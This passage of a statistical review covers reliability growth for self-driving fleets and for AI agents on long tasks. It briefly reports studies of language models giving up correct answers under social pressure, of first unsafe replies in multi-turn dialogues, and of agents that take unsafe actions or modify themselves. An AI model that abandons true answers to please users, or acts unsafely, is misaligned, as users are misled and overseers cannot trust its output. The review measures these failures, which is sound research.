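None of the fleets shows a detectable difference between cars. This is plausible because cars in a fleet probably run much the same software, but the test could easily have missed moderate differences. Three of the fleets averaged fewer than two disengagements per car, and Cruise averaged only one for every two cars. If Waymo's cars had varied as much as the air conditioners (δ = 0.11) and had all driven equal distances, a one-sided 5% test would have detected the variation only about half the time. For Pony AI's 23 cars, it would have detected the same variation about one time in six.

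Pony AI's result also does not rule out that the first two cars were worse than the others. If a car disengages unusually often throughout a period when few others are driving, the model can attribute its disengagements to a high baseline at that time instead of to the car. The estimated δ can then be zero even though the cars differ.

Hong and colleagues also used the spline to check the three standard curves. They refitted the spline repeatedly, giving the cars random weights each time, to produce a 95% band around it. A standard curve that stays inside the band is consistent with the data, and all three stayed inside for Waymo, Cruise and Zoox. Pony AI's band was very wide because changing the weight of either early car changed the spline so much.

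Passing this check is only modest evidence that a curve is correct. Hong and colleagues simulated fleets of 50 to 1,000 cars, with about 1.8 disengagements per car, and tested whether a Gompertz curve would pass. The Gompertz model was right in one scenario, wrong only late in the record in another, and badly wrong in the third. With small fleets, the curve usually passed when it was right or nearly right. The badly wrong curve failed reliably only when the fleet was large. The band was also meant to contain the true curve 95% of the time, but it did so less often in small fleets and came close to 95% only with more than 200 cars. Pony AI and Zoox had fewer cars than the smallest simulated fleet. Cruise had 304 cars but 154 disengagements, about as many as 85 simulated cars would have.

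The Gompertz model had fewer parameters than the spline, so its estimates were more accurate when it was the right model. But adding more cars hardly reduced its error when it was badly wrong.

### A second look at the same records

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, returned to the same disengagements in September 2026. Yili Hong worked on both studies. The new analysis adds up each fleet's disengagements by month and assumes that the rate per mile changes by a constant percentage:

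expected disengagements in month t = e^(c + b·t)·(miles in month t)

This is the log-linear intensity that JMP fitted to the Halfbeak engine, with mileage as the exposure. The slope b is roughly the proportional change in intensity per month, so b = −0.07 means a fall of about 7% per month.

Pan and colleagues then checked whether the monthly counts varied more than a Poisson process allows, which statisticians call overdispersion. For each month, they squared the difference between the observed and expected counts and divided by the expected count. They then divided the sum of these values by the number of months minus two, because the model has two fitted parameters. The result, φ, should be about 1 if the counts are Poisson. If φ is larger, the usual standard errors are too small, and multiplying them by √φ corrects them.

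| Fleet | Slope b | Change per month | φ | Adjusted standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −0.021 | −2.1% | 2.03 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | −0.072 | −7.0% | 1.09 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | −0.146 | −13.6% | 2.99 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | +0.008 | +0.8% | 1.12 | 0.023 |

Cruise and Pony AI still improved by this measure. Waymo's slope is only 1.3 adjusted standard errors below zero, so its apparent improvement could easily be chance. Even without the adjustment, the slope is about 1.9 standard errors below zero, just short of the usual 1.96 threshold.

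Waymo may still have been improving. The 95% interval for its slope runs from about −0.052 to +0.010, or anything from a 70% fall to a 27% rise in its rate between the first month and the last. The data for Zoox are even less informative. Its estimated slope is close to zero, but its rate could have more than halved or more than tripled over the same period.

The overdispersion is consistent with the earlier finding that cars in a fleet did not differ, because it can come from changes over time that affect every car equally. Suppose a fleet's software is twice as bad every other month, so that the fleet averages 6 disengagements in good months and 12 in bad ones. Every car is affected equally, so δ is zero. The monthly counts average 9, but their variance is 9 from Poisson chance plus 9 from the alternation, which gives φ = 2. Waymo's actual figures are close to these, with an average of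 9.3 a month and φ of 2.03.

Pan and colleagues list changes in routes, changes in the fleet and clusters of bad months as possible causes of the extra variation. Multiplying the standard error by √φ allows for this variation but doesn't explain it. One disengagement might also make another more likely, which would break the Poisson assumption of independence. Zheng and colleagues describe a simulator experiment with this kind of dependence, in which errors in a car's object-detection modules spread to the module that locates objects. A model that allowed errors to trigger others predicted them better than ordinary Poisson processes did. For Pony AI, some of the extra variation probably comes from fitting a steady percentage decline to data that include an early burst of disengagements from two cars.

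### Why the conclusions about Waymo differ

Using monthly totals is not the main reason, because the 2022 estimates already depended only on event dates and the fleet's monthly mileage, as the simplified likelihood shows. The reanalysis therefore lost little beyond the exact day of each event. The fitted trends are also consistent. For Waymo, a straight line through the logarithm of the 2022 Gompertz curve has a slope of about −0.014 per month, well within the margin of error around the reanalysis's −0.021.

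The standard of evidence changed between the two studies. In 2022, Hong and colleagues picked the best of several curves, none of which was a constant rate, and described its trend. Their intervals for the standard curves assumed Poisson variation. Pan and colleagues tested whether the trend differed from zero after allowing for overdispersion. They advise continuing to monitor Waymo instead of reporting progress.

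The spline treats Waymo's ups and downs as real changes in the failure rate, whereas the log-linear model treats them as extra noise. When Hong and colleagues fitted a separate constant rate to each month, the same bumps appeared, so the spline didn't create them. But if the bumps are noise, ordinary AIC overstates the spline's advantage. Dividing the log-likelihoods by Waymo's φ of 2.03, a common correction, would reduce the spline's lead over the Gompertz curve from 13.5 AIC points to less than 6. To decide which view is right, researchers would need to know what happened in the bad months, such as whether Waymo updated its software or moved to busier streets, and the public mileage and event files don't record that.

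### Planning a test from the fitted curve

Zhao and colleagues recommended growth models for estimating how far cars must drive to produce enough disengagements to study. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses these models to design a pass-or-fail test. Each plan specifies the number of cars, the number of days and the most disengagements the fleet can have and still pass.

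The plans balance two risks. The consumer's risk is the probability that a fleet that passed the test has an unacceptably high failure rate, and the producer's risk is the probability that a fleet that failed the test has a good one. Allowing more disengagements lowers the producer's risk but raises the consumer's. The company has to test for longer to lower both.

To calculate these risks, Zheng and colleagues fitted the finite-failure Weibull model to the 2017–2019 records, mainly Waymo's. They used a Bayesian analysis, which gives a range of plausible curves instead of a single one, and extended the curves beyond November 2019. In one example, five cars each drive 200 miles a day, and the requirement concerns their average rate over the next two years. A rate of 0.066 disengagements per thousand miles or more is unacceptable, and 0.045 or less is good. With the consumer's risk capped at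 0.13, they offer these plans:

| Days per car | Disengagements allowed | Consumer's risk | Producer's risk | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | 11 | 0.126 | 0.144 | 70% |
| 252 | 19 | 0.130 | 0.060 | 81% |

The consumer's risk of 0.126 is the probability that a fleet is bad given that it passed the test, not the probability that a bad fleet passes. In the shorter test, the cars drive 157,000 miles, so a fleet with a constant rate of 0.066 per thousand miles would average about 10.4 disengagements and pass 65% of the time. The consumer's risk is low partly because Waymo's earlier record already made a bad rate seem unlikely.

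The plan also assumes that the fitted decline continues. If Waymo's rate had stayed at its two-year average of 0.083 per thousand miles, the fleet would not meet the requirement, and it would pass the shorter test about 35% of the time instead of 70%. Pan and colleagues could not rule out a constant rate for Waymo, so a planner should compare the results under both assumptions.

Zheng and colleagues also provide plans for a rate that has stopped changing, where only the total number of car-days matters, so ten cars for 130 days are equivalent to five cars for 260. One such plan uses 1,302 car-days at 210 miles a day and allows 21 disengagements, with a consumer's risk of 0.086 and a producer's risk of 0.099. These risks are not directly comparable with those in the five-car example, because this plan sets higher limits for good and unacceptable rates. When the rate is changing, the schedule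 also matters, because a longer test includes later versions of the software.

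## Waymo's disengagements by cause and its driverless service

*Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) fitted a power law to the disengagements of Waymo's test cars in San Francisco and treated software and perception problems separately. The four-fleet study and its 2026 reanalysis pooled each company's disengagements across all causes, and neither fitted a power law.

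The data come from California's disengagement reports up to November 2022 and cover only cars that entered service in April 2019 or later, because the histories of some older cars were incomplete. A "perception discrepancy", one of the causes listed in the reports, means that a camera, radar or lidar (a laser sensor) failed to detect objects accurately.

All the software discrepancies happened between January 2021 and April 2022. All but one of the affected cars had entered service between December 2020 and November 2021, so Jäger and colleagues limited the software analysis to cars that entered service in those months. They did not know which software versions the cars ran. Because most of the discrepancies came from cars that had entered service within a few months of each other, they assumed these cars shared a version and received any updates together.

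| Cause | Intensity by days in service | Intensity by miles driven |
|---|---|---|
| Software | rises, then falls after about six months | irregular up to 1,000 miles, then rises and falls |
| Perception | roughly constant after about 100 days | rises, especially beyond 18,000 miles |

For software, the power law fitted poorly on both scales, and Jäger and colleagues concluded that it could not support a forecast. They judged the fit mainly from plots and reported no goodness-of-fit statistic, so it is hard to say how much of the mismatch could be chance. The fall in software discrepancies is less doubtful, because the reports list none from May to November 2022. Better software would explain this, but so would easier routes or a change in how Waymo labelled its disengagements.

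There is little data on perception disengagements. After the first 100 days, a car averaged about one every four years, which gives it about a 22% chance of having one in a year. The results also cover only some of one company's cars. They show that a power law can fail on self-driving data, but not how often it does.

### Why one exponent cannot describe a rise and a fall

A power-law intensity always falls if β is below 1 and always rises if β is above 1. Statistical software will still fit a β to a record in which the intensity both rises and falls, but the estimate then depends on when the record ends.

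Suppose a fleet has 0.02 failures a day for 100 days, 0.06 a day for the next 100, and 0.01 a day after that. Applying Crow's estimate to the expected failures gives:

| Record ends at day | Expected failures | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 1.53 |
| 300 | 9 | 1.04 |
| 500 | 11 | 0.80 |

By day 300 the failure rate had tripled and then dropped by five sixths, but an engineer who stopped there would conclude that it had been steady.

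Jäger and colleagues suggest curves that can rise and then fall, such as the inverse Weibull, but they did not fit one. The intensity of the finite-failure Weibull model also rises and then falls if θ3 is above 1. It peaks when θ2·t^θ3 = (θ3 − 1)/θ3, so with θ3 = 2 the peak comes after 39% of the eventual failures. If that peak is at day 180, the intensity falls to 45% of its peak by day 360 and 5% by day 540. This resembles the pattern in the software discrepancies, but even if the model fitted them well, it would still need testing on later data. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), which reviews statistical models for self-driving cars, warns against trusting any growth model in advance.

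### Days, miles and dates

The intensity of perception disengagements was steady by days but rose by miles. Both can be true of the same car if it drives fewer miles per day later on, because its rate per mile is its rate per day divided by the miles it drives per day. For example, suppose a car averages one perception disengagement every 1,000 days. If it drives 100 miles a day until it reaches 18,000 miles and 40 miles a day afterwards, its rate per day stays the same, but its rate per 1,000 miles rises from 0.01 to 0.025.

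Alternatively, sensors may wear or drift out of alignment with use, in which case high-mileage cars need maintenance. Or perhaps only the most heavily used cars reached 18,000 miles, and Waymo sent those cars to places where driving is harder. An engineer would need each car's routes and repair history to tell which explanation is right.

Neither a car's age nor its mileage is an obvious measure of time for software, because an update can reach a whole fleet on the same date, when the cars have different ages. If an update on 1 July 2021 removed a fault, a car that entered service in mid-December 2020 would improve at about day 200, and one that entered in mid-May would improve at about day 50. Averaging the cars by age would make this sudden drop in failures look like a gradual decline. Jäger and colleagues reduced this problem by studying cars that mostly started at about the same time.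 But such cars are about the same age on any given date, so the analysis cannot show whether disengagements changed with age or with calendar date.

New roads can also bend the curve when the cars stay the same, much as rough ground did in the tank example. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a study of how to price insurance for driverless cars, estimates that Waymo had 2.90 reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 7.23 in Los Angeles. These figures include minor crashes and those that other drivers caused. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles in Phoenix and then another 10 million in each city, at exactly these rates. The expected total grows from 29 crashes at 10 million miles to 130 at 30 million, which gives

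β = ln(130/29) / ln 3 = 1.37

The fleet seems to be deteriorating, although its crash rate in each city is constant.

### Separate rates for versions, periods and places

The simplest way to allow for updates is to give each software version its own constant rate, equal to its failures divided by its miles, but frequent updates leave few failures for each version. If one version has 12 disengagements in 100,000 miles and the next has 5 in the same distance, the estimated rate falls by more than half. If the two versions were equally good, a split of the 17 disengagements at least this favorable to the second would still occur about 7% of the time.

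Analysts can partly overcome this by pulling each estimate towards the overall average, as the frailty model did for individual aircraft. In a simplified form of Jang's model for cities, a city's own record gets a weight of 0.5 after four crashes and 0.9 after 36, if the logarithms of the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.5. Analysts could use the same method for versions.

Jang's full model describes the logarithm of the crash rate with separate terms for the city, the software version, each combination of the two, and conditions such as road type, rain and darkness. Jang applied it to 648 Waymo crashes over an estimated 116 million miles from June 2025 to April 2026. In tests that predicted each city from the other three, letting the crash rate differ between cities worked far better than assuming a single rate.

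The version estimates are much less convincing. One version label accounts for about 99% of the crashes, and its estimated crash rate is about 14 times that of an older version. Waymo does not publish mileage by version, so a version that drives most of the miles can look like one that crashes often. The labels are also too broad to identify individual updates. These data cannot show the size of the discontinuous change in risk that Jang attributes to each release.

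Change-point models need no version labels because they estimate when the pattern of failures shifted. *Exploring Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 JMP talk by a statistics student at Virginia Tech, fitted a two-part power law to Waymo's collisions in California's testing programme. β was 2.09 before the change point in August 2022 and 1.17 after it. Dividing the record by eye into nine phases gave a β below 1 in only two.

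The talk interprets a β above 1 as rising risk, but the model counts collisions by date and ignores mileage, so more driving alone could also produce a β above 1. The talk separately plots collisions per mile and describes the rate as relatively low.

Changes in mileage can also produce change points. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found five change points in California's monthly collision counts for all companies between January 2019 and February 2025, none of them in August 2022. They suggest that some reflect pandemic-era changes in testing and the suspension of Cruise's operations, which altered how much the cars drove.

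Abraham and colleagues divided the number of incidents in a database of news reports by the autonomous miles driven in California. From December 2020 to November 2024, the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, but a trend that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.27). News coverage also misses many minor crashes, so even a clear decline would have been weak evidence that the cars had become safer.

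### Testing driverless cars against a constant rate

For Waymo's driverless cars, Jäger and colleagues assumed a constant crash rate instead of fitting growth curves. The cars had driven 1,240,569 miles in California by February 2024 and had reported 21 crashes since March 2022. From the crash reports, the researchers judged that the Waymo car was at fault in five and that at most two of those carried a meaningful risk of injury.

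They compared this with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, for whom they estimated one such at-fault crash every 170,054 miles. At that rate, the Waymo cars would have had 7.3. The chance of two or fewer is

e^(−7.3)·(1 + 7.3 + 7.3²/2) ≈ 2.4%

so they reported 97.6% confidence that the cars were at least as reliable as the human drivers.

The calculation uses only the total crashes and total miles, so the order of the crashes makes no difference. If both had happened in the last 240,569 miles, after a bad update, the confidence would still be 97.6%, even though the cars would recently have averaged one such crash every 120,000 miles, worse than the human benchmark. If failures follow a Poisson process with a changing intensity, the test still applies to the average rate over the whole record. Applying it to the cars now on the road requires the rate to have stayed constant.

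Two crashes are far too few to check whether the rate is constant. In a power-law fit to two failures, the 95% interval for β runs from 0.12 to 2.8 times the estimate. A constant rate is therefore a reasonable simplification for so small a record, as long as it is treated as an assumption.

### Has the driverless crash rate changed?

Waymo has now driven enough driverless miles to allow a better analysis. Its safety page counts crashes with any reported injury and crashes in which an airbag deployed, regardless of fault. Waymo says most of its safety research combines all software and hardware releases because dividing the miles by release would weaken the statistics.

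Waymo's driverless cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over the 271.3 million miles they drove through June 2026. But if a new release doubled that rate for the next 10 million miles, the pooled rate would rise only to 0.70.

The page's figures are cumulative, so subtracting an earlier edition from a later one isolates the more recent driving. Each city's crash count is its published rate multiplied by its mileage, rounded to a whole number. The table shows the results for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, the four cities in both editions, with rates per million miles in brackets. The last column gives the exponent of a power law through the two cumulative totals.

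| | Through December 2025 | January–June 2026 | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 170.7 million | 92.0 million | – |
| Injury crashes | 122 (0.71) | 54 (0.59) | 0.85 |
| Airbag crashes | 48 (0.28) | 30 (0.33) | 1.13 |

The injury crash rate fell by 18% and the airbag crash rate rose by 16%, but neither change is statistically significant. The 95% interval for β is roughly 0.6 to 1.1 for injury crashes and 0.75 to 1.6 for airbag crashes, and both intervals include 1, which means a constant rate.

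A shift in miles toward Los Angeles, which had the highest injury rate, hides part of the fall in injury crashes. The city accounted for 22% of the earlier miles and 32% of the new ones. At each city's earlier rate, the new miles would have produced about 69 injury crashes instead of 54. Adjusted this way, the decline is 22%, but the interval still runs from a 43% fall to a 9% rise.

Where the cars drive within a city can also change. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark to reflect where its cars drive, and between the two editions the San Francisco benchmark for injury crashes fell from 7.47 to 6.71 per million miles. The cars may have been driving more in quieter areas, though Waymo (2025) notes that its data and methods also change between releases. Revisions to older crash records would also affect the subtraction.

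Including earlier data adds miles to the comparison, but the earlier figures are less certain. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) reported an injury-crash rate of 0.41 per million miles through October 2023. That is lower than any later figure in the table, but it is based on only three crashes in 7.14 million miles, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.09 to 1.2.

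Counts from a technology newsletter suggest that Waymo's crash rate has fallen. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* counts roughly 60 crashes with an injury or airbag deployment in about the first 50 million miles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* counts 78 in reports from August 2025 to March 2026, when Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles. The rate would have fallen from about 1.2 to 0.8 per million miles. If the round figures were exact, a constant rate would produce a difference this large less than 2% of the time. If the first period covered 55 million miles instead, the chance would be about 5%. This is the best sign of a decline in these records, but it depends on approximate mileage and does not account for the change in cities.

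Counts of all crashes are less suitable for judging a trend, because the federal reporting rules changed in 2025. Before then, companies had to report incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the US insurance research institute IIHS. A drop in reported crashes after the change could therefore come from the new reporting threshold.

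For the rest of the industry, the main obstacle is the lack of mileage data. IIHS notes that Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless miles and other companies do not. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that all self-driving cars in the US drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The 2025 figure uses the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the total, 49% and 68%. Using only one of them would give about 234 million or 137 million miles, so the same number of crashes could give rates that differ by a factor of 1.7.

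## AI agents on long tasks

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, for example by writing code, running it and reading the results. Agents have no equivalent of California's mileage reports, so most of what researchers know about how agents' failures depend on time comes from benchmarks. In these benchmarks, an agent attempts tasks that would take a skilled person from a second to many hours, and each attempt either succeeds or fails.

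The best-known record of this kind comes from METR, a research non-profit, which introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and a later version has 228. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), software engineers attempted each task, typically about four times in total, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's value instead. Agents usually attempt each task several times.

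For each agent, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a logistic curve to the results:

success rate = 1/[1 + (t/h)^b]

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and b controls how steeply success falls as t increases. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

An attempt can fail only once, so its risk of failure is a hazard rate, not the failure intensity of a repaired system. A shape parameter below 1 would mean that this risk falls as the attempt proceeds, not that the agent improved between versions. Improvement between versions would show up as a longer time horizon.

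The data also do not show when during a task an agent failed. Analysts instead infer the hazard by comparing tasks of different lengths, as though a one-hour task were a half-hour task with another half hour added. They measure length by how long the task takes a person, although agents usually work much faster.

### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard for each minute a human would need to do the task. If the hazard is λ, the chance of completing a t-minute task is e^(−λt), and the 50% horizon is a half-life, equal to (ln 2)/λ. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The hazard would be constant if a long task were a series of small ones,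 all of which had to succeed, and the agent could not recover from a mistake.

Ord fitted exponential curves to METR's success rates for six agents and compared them by eye with METR's logistic curves. The exponential curves fitted better for some agents, worse for others, and about equally well overall. Ord preferred the exponential because it is simpler, with one parameter instead of two, but he called for a formal test.

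A constant hazard also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. METR's paper describes 80% horizons as generally roughly 0.2 times the 50% horizons. On a Weibull curve, these ratios correspond to shapes of about 0.83 and 0.70, which already hinted that success did not fall exponentially.

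The human results departed further from a constant hazard. People succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long, but they actually succeeded on more than 20%.

### Replacing the constant hazard with a Weibull one

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

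success rate = exp[−(t/η)^k]

The hazard is proportional to t^(k−1), so Ord's model is the special case k = 1. The estimated k was below 1 for every agent, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading agents, and about 0.37 for humans. More capable agents had lower hazards overall, but k was not clearly related to capability.

Hamilton calculated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, and resampling whole tasks gave similar intervals. In February, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because k was significantly below 1 for every agent. He put the typical value at about 0.6.

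Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. The length at which it succeeds with probability p is

t = 60·(ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k)

| Success rate | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 10% | 199 minutes | 444 minutes | about 26 hours |

For the same 50% horizon, a lower shape parameter makes the agent less reliable on tasks shorter than the horizon and more reliable on longer ones. The 99% row is an extrapolation, and a task of 0.04 seconds has no practical meaning.

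The Weibull curve clearly improves on the exponential, but it has no clear advantage over METR's logistic curve. Hamilton compared the Weibull and logistic curves using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters much as AIC does. Each curve scored better for seven agents, and the logistic scored slightly better in a combined model of all the agents. In March, METR (2026) tested a wider range of curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting its results. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every agent did best, while the Weibull and the ordinary logistic performed about equally well.

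The choice between the Weibull and logistic curves matters mainly at high reliability. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic does. The gap depends on how the curves are matched. For the 60-minute agent with k = 0.6, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon of 3 seconds, while a logistic curve with the same slope at the 50% point gives 14 seconds. The existing data cannot settle which curve is right. METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored.

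### Why the hazard might appear to fall

Hamilton suggests that humans have a lower k because they are better at correcting errors. But correcting errors is not enough by itself to make the hazard fall during a task. If an agent repairs 80% of its mistakes throughout the task, its hazard is a fifth of what it would otherwise be but still constant. For the hazard to fall, the agent would have to get better at avoiding or repairing mistakes as it went along, perhaps because it had learned how the code worked or written tests for it.

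Failures at the start of a task could also lower k. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard with a half-life of 60 minutes, but also fails 5% of tasks of every length because it misreads them at the start. Its success rate is 94% on one-minute tasks and 47.5% on one-hour tasks. A Weibull curve through those two points has k = 0.60, although the hazard is constant after the start. METR found that agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and that these failures strongly affect its curves. When it changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the fitted 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the agent's record had improved.

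Another possibility, which Ord raised in his original paper, is that some tasks are harder per minute than others. Mixing tasks with different constant hazards produces a falling overall hazard, as with Proschan's aircraft. If half the tasks of every length have a half-life of 20 minutes and the other half 180 minutes, the agent succeeds on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. A Weibull curve through those two success rates has k = 0.66.

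In November 2026, Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* showed that little can be inferred from the fitted curve about how the failure rate changes within a task. Zhao models the chance of success on a task of length t as exp[−Z·(t/s)^k], where s is a fixed time scale and Z measures the task's difficulty. Variation in Z flattens the overall success curve, so if Z varies in the same way at every length, a Weibull shape fitted to all the tasks can be no higher than the true k. A fitted shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a true k of 0.6, 1 or 2. METR could not narrow these possibilities by adding tasks, because the fitted shape would stay the same.

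Another explanation is that human time is a poor measure of how many steps a task takes an agent. Suppose the agent has a constant chance of failure per step, but a task that takes a person ten times as long requires only four times as many steps. The number of steps then grows roughly as t^0.6, where t is human time, so the agent's success rate follows a Weibull curve in t with k of about 0.6. Nguyen and Fithian found suggestive evidence for this explanation. Across 26 AI models, difficulty hardly increased between tasks of 2 and 30 human minutes, but rose steadily with the logarithm of human time outside that range. A single k fitted to all the tasks averages over these ranges.

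Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the Weibull curve's 50% horizon by 39%, to 6 hours 49 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 14 minutes. These changes imply that k rises from about 0.5 to 0.66. METR warns that such corrections are very uncertain, but the rise in k suggests that noise accounts for part of the apparent decline in hazard.

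### Repeated attempts at the same task

Zhao used METR's repeated attempts to separate difficult tasks from a falling hazard. If two attempts at a task are independent, the chance that both succeed is

exp[−2Z·(t/s)^k] = exp[−Z·(2^(1/k)·t/s)^k]

The chance that two attempts at a task both succeed is the chance that one attempt would succeed on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. With k = 1, two attempts at 30-minute tasks should both succeed as often as one attempt at 60-minute tasks. The matching length is 95 minutes with k = 0.6 and 42 minutes with k = 2. Comparing the success curve for pairs of attempts with the curve for single attempts therefore gives an estimate of k that accounts for differences in difficulty.

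None of the intervals in Zhao's main analyses lay entirely below k = 1, so the evidence for a falling hazard disappeared. For agents with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, many intervals lay entirely above 1, which would mean that the hazard rises during a task:

| Attempts compared | Original METR data | Later METR data |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5 of 5 agents | 9 of 10 agents |
| Pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
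| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

Batches matter because attempts launched together may fail for a shared technical reason, which makes the task look harder than it is and raises the estimate of k. The last row is a stronger reason for caution, because the result disappears in the later data when the analysis uses only tasks that people completed under timed conditions. Zhao cites an anonymous conference submission that independently found shape parameters above 1 after a similar correction.

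Both analyses assume that difficulty does not change with length, so the first half hour of a one-hour task should be as hard as a complete half-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which every step depended on the one before. The language model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains of 24 steps and the same chains extended to 48 steps, with eight runs per chain at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs on the short version but only 573 of 800 on the long one. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to cause most of the difference. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the shared steps when the chain was longer.

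If METR's longer tasks are harder from the start, success falls faster with length and the estimate of k is too high. Zhao proved that one generally cannot detect this from data recorded only at the end of a task. An estimated k of 1.5 could mean that errors build up during an attempt, or that difficulty grows faster than human time.

The arithmetic runs do provide direct evidence of a rising hazard, because Zhao could check every step. With a constant hazard, a model that gets the first 24 steps right 72% of the time should complete all 48 at least half the time. The actual rate was about 50 percentage points below the constant-hazard prediction. When given the correct value for step 24, Qwen3-8B solved the second half almost as reliably as a short chain, so the second half was not harder in itself. However, these are small models doing arithmetic, and an agent writing software can run tests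 and go back to fix a mistake.

Separating the explanations for real agents would require records from inside each attempt. Repeated attempts, which METR already makes, show how much tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao recommends also recording whether the work is correct at a fixed checkpoint, and giving agents a shorter and a longer version of the same task. A log of individual mistakes would show whether agents repair a larger share of them later in a task, as they must if the recovery explanation is right. Researchers could also measure progress in steps or tool calls instead of human-minutes. If the hazard per step were constant while the hazard per human-minute fell, the decline would be due to measuring in human-minutes.

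### First errors in conversations

Researchers who study long conversations can tell when a failure happens because they check every reply. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) analysed 36,951 turns with nine language models. Each conversation began with a question that the model answered correctly, followed by up to eight messages that pressed it to change its answer, for example by appealing to experts or speaking rudely. The paper defines failure as the first turn on which the model abandoned its correct answer.

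Weibull and log-logistic models ranked conversations by time to failure equally well, and the Weibull model's predicted probabilities were slightly more accurate. Eight turns are too few to strongly favour either model. Li and colleagues also found that abrupt changes of subject from one message to the next raised the hazard, while more total change was associated with a lower hazard. They suggest that AI models adapt in conversations that survive several changes. These conversations may also have been easier from the start, which would produce the same pattern without any adaptation.

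In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) estimated a separate hazard for each step instead of assuming a Weibull shape. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. In 84,540 runs with eight families of models, an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. Agents took the small reward at the start in about 6% of runs, and the average hazard then fell to 0.6 to 0.7% per step. This steep fall may be another mixing effect, because the average combines many different instructions and models that differed in how likely they were to wait. Taking the small reward was also permitted, so these hazards may be a poor guide to mistakes in useful work.

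Survival curves can also compare versions of a model without assuming a shape for the hazard. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) does this for the first unsafe reply in ten-turn dialogues. It uses the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies the shares of remaining dialogues that stay safe at each turn. If 10 of 100 dialogues fail on the first turn and 9 of the remaining 90 on the second, the estimated survival is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Models with the paper's safety training stayed safe longer than the original models, which is an improvement between versions whether the hazard within a dialogue rose or fell.

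### Repeated failures in deployed agents

All these studies stop at the first failure. Estimating a failure intensity requires a record of an agent that stays in service while it repeatedly fails and is fixed. No published log of this kind supports a power-law intensity for a deployed agent. Pan and colleagues report that the field still lacks a repository linking agents' failures to their exposure and operating conditions. Registries of agent incidents can help engineers find similar cases, but like DR-AIR's incident file, they cannot supply failure rates.

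In its original paper, METR found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months across successive AI models. Under Ord's constant-hazard model, this means that the hazard per human-minute halved over the same period, falling about 9% a month, which is a log-linear decline rather than a power law. But METR was comparing different AI models on a benchmark, so the trend does not show how often any one agent failed in service, or whether fixes made it more reliable.

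Pan and colleagues recommend defining a failure in advance, such as an unsafe action or the use of outdated information from memory, and counting exposure in task-hours or tool calls. They also recommend logging the severity of each failure, any correction, and changes to the model, tools, memory and permissions. If an agent changes itself and keeps the change, they would treat the change as a repair and compare the agent's failures before and after it.

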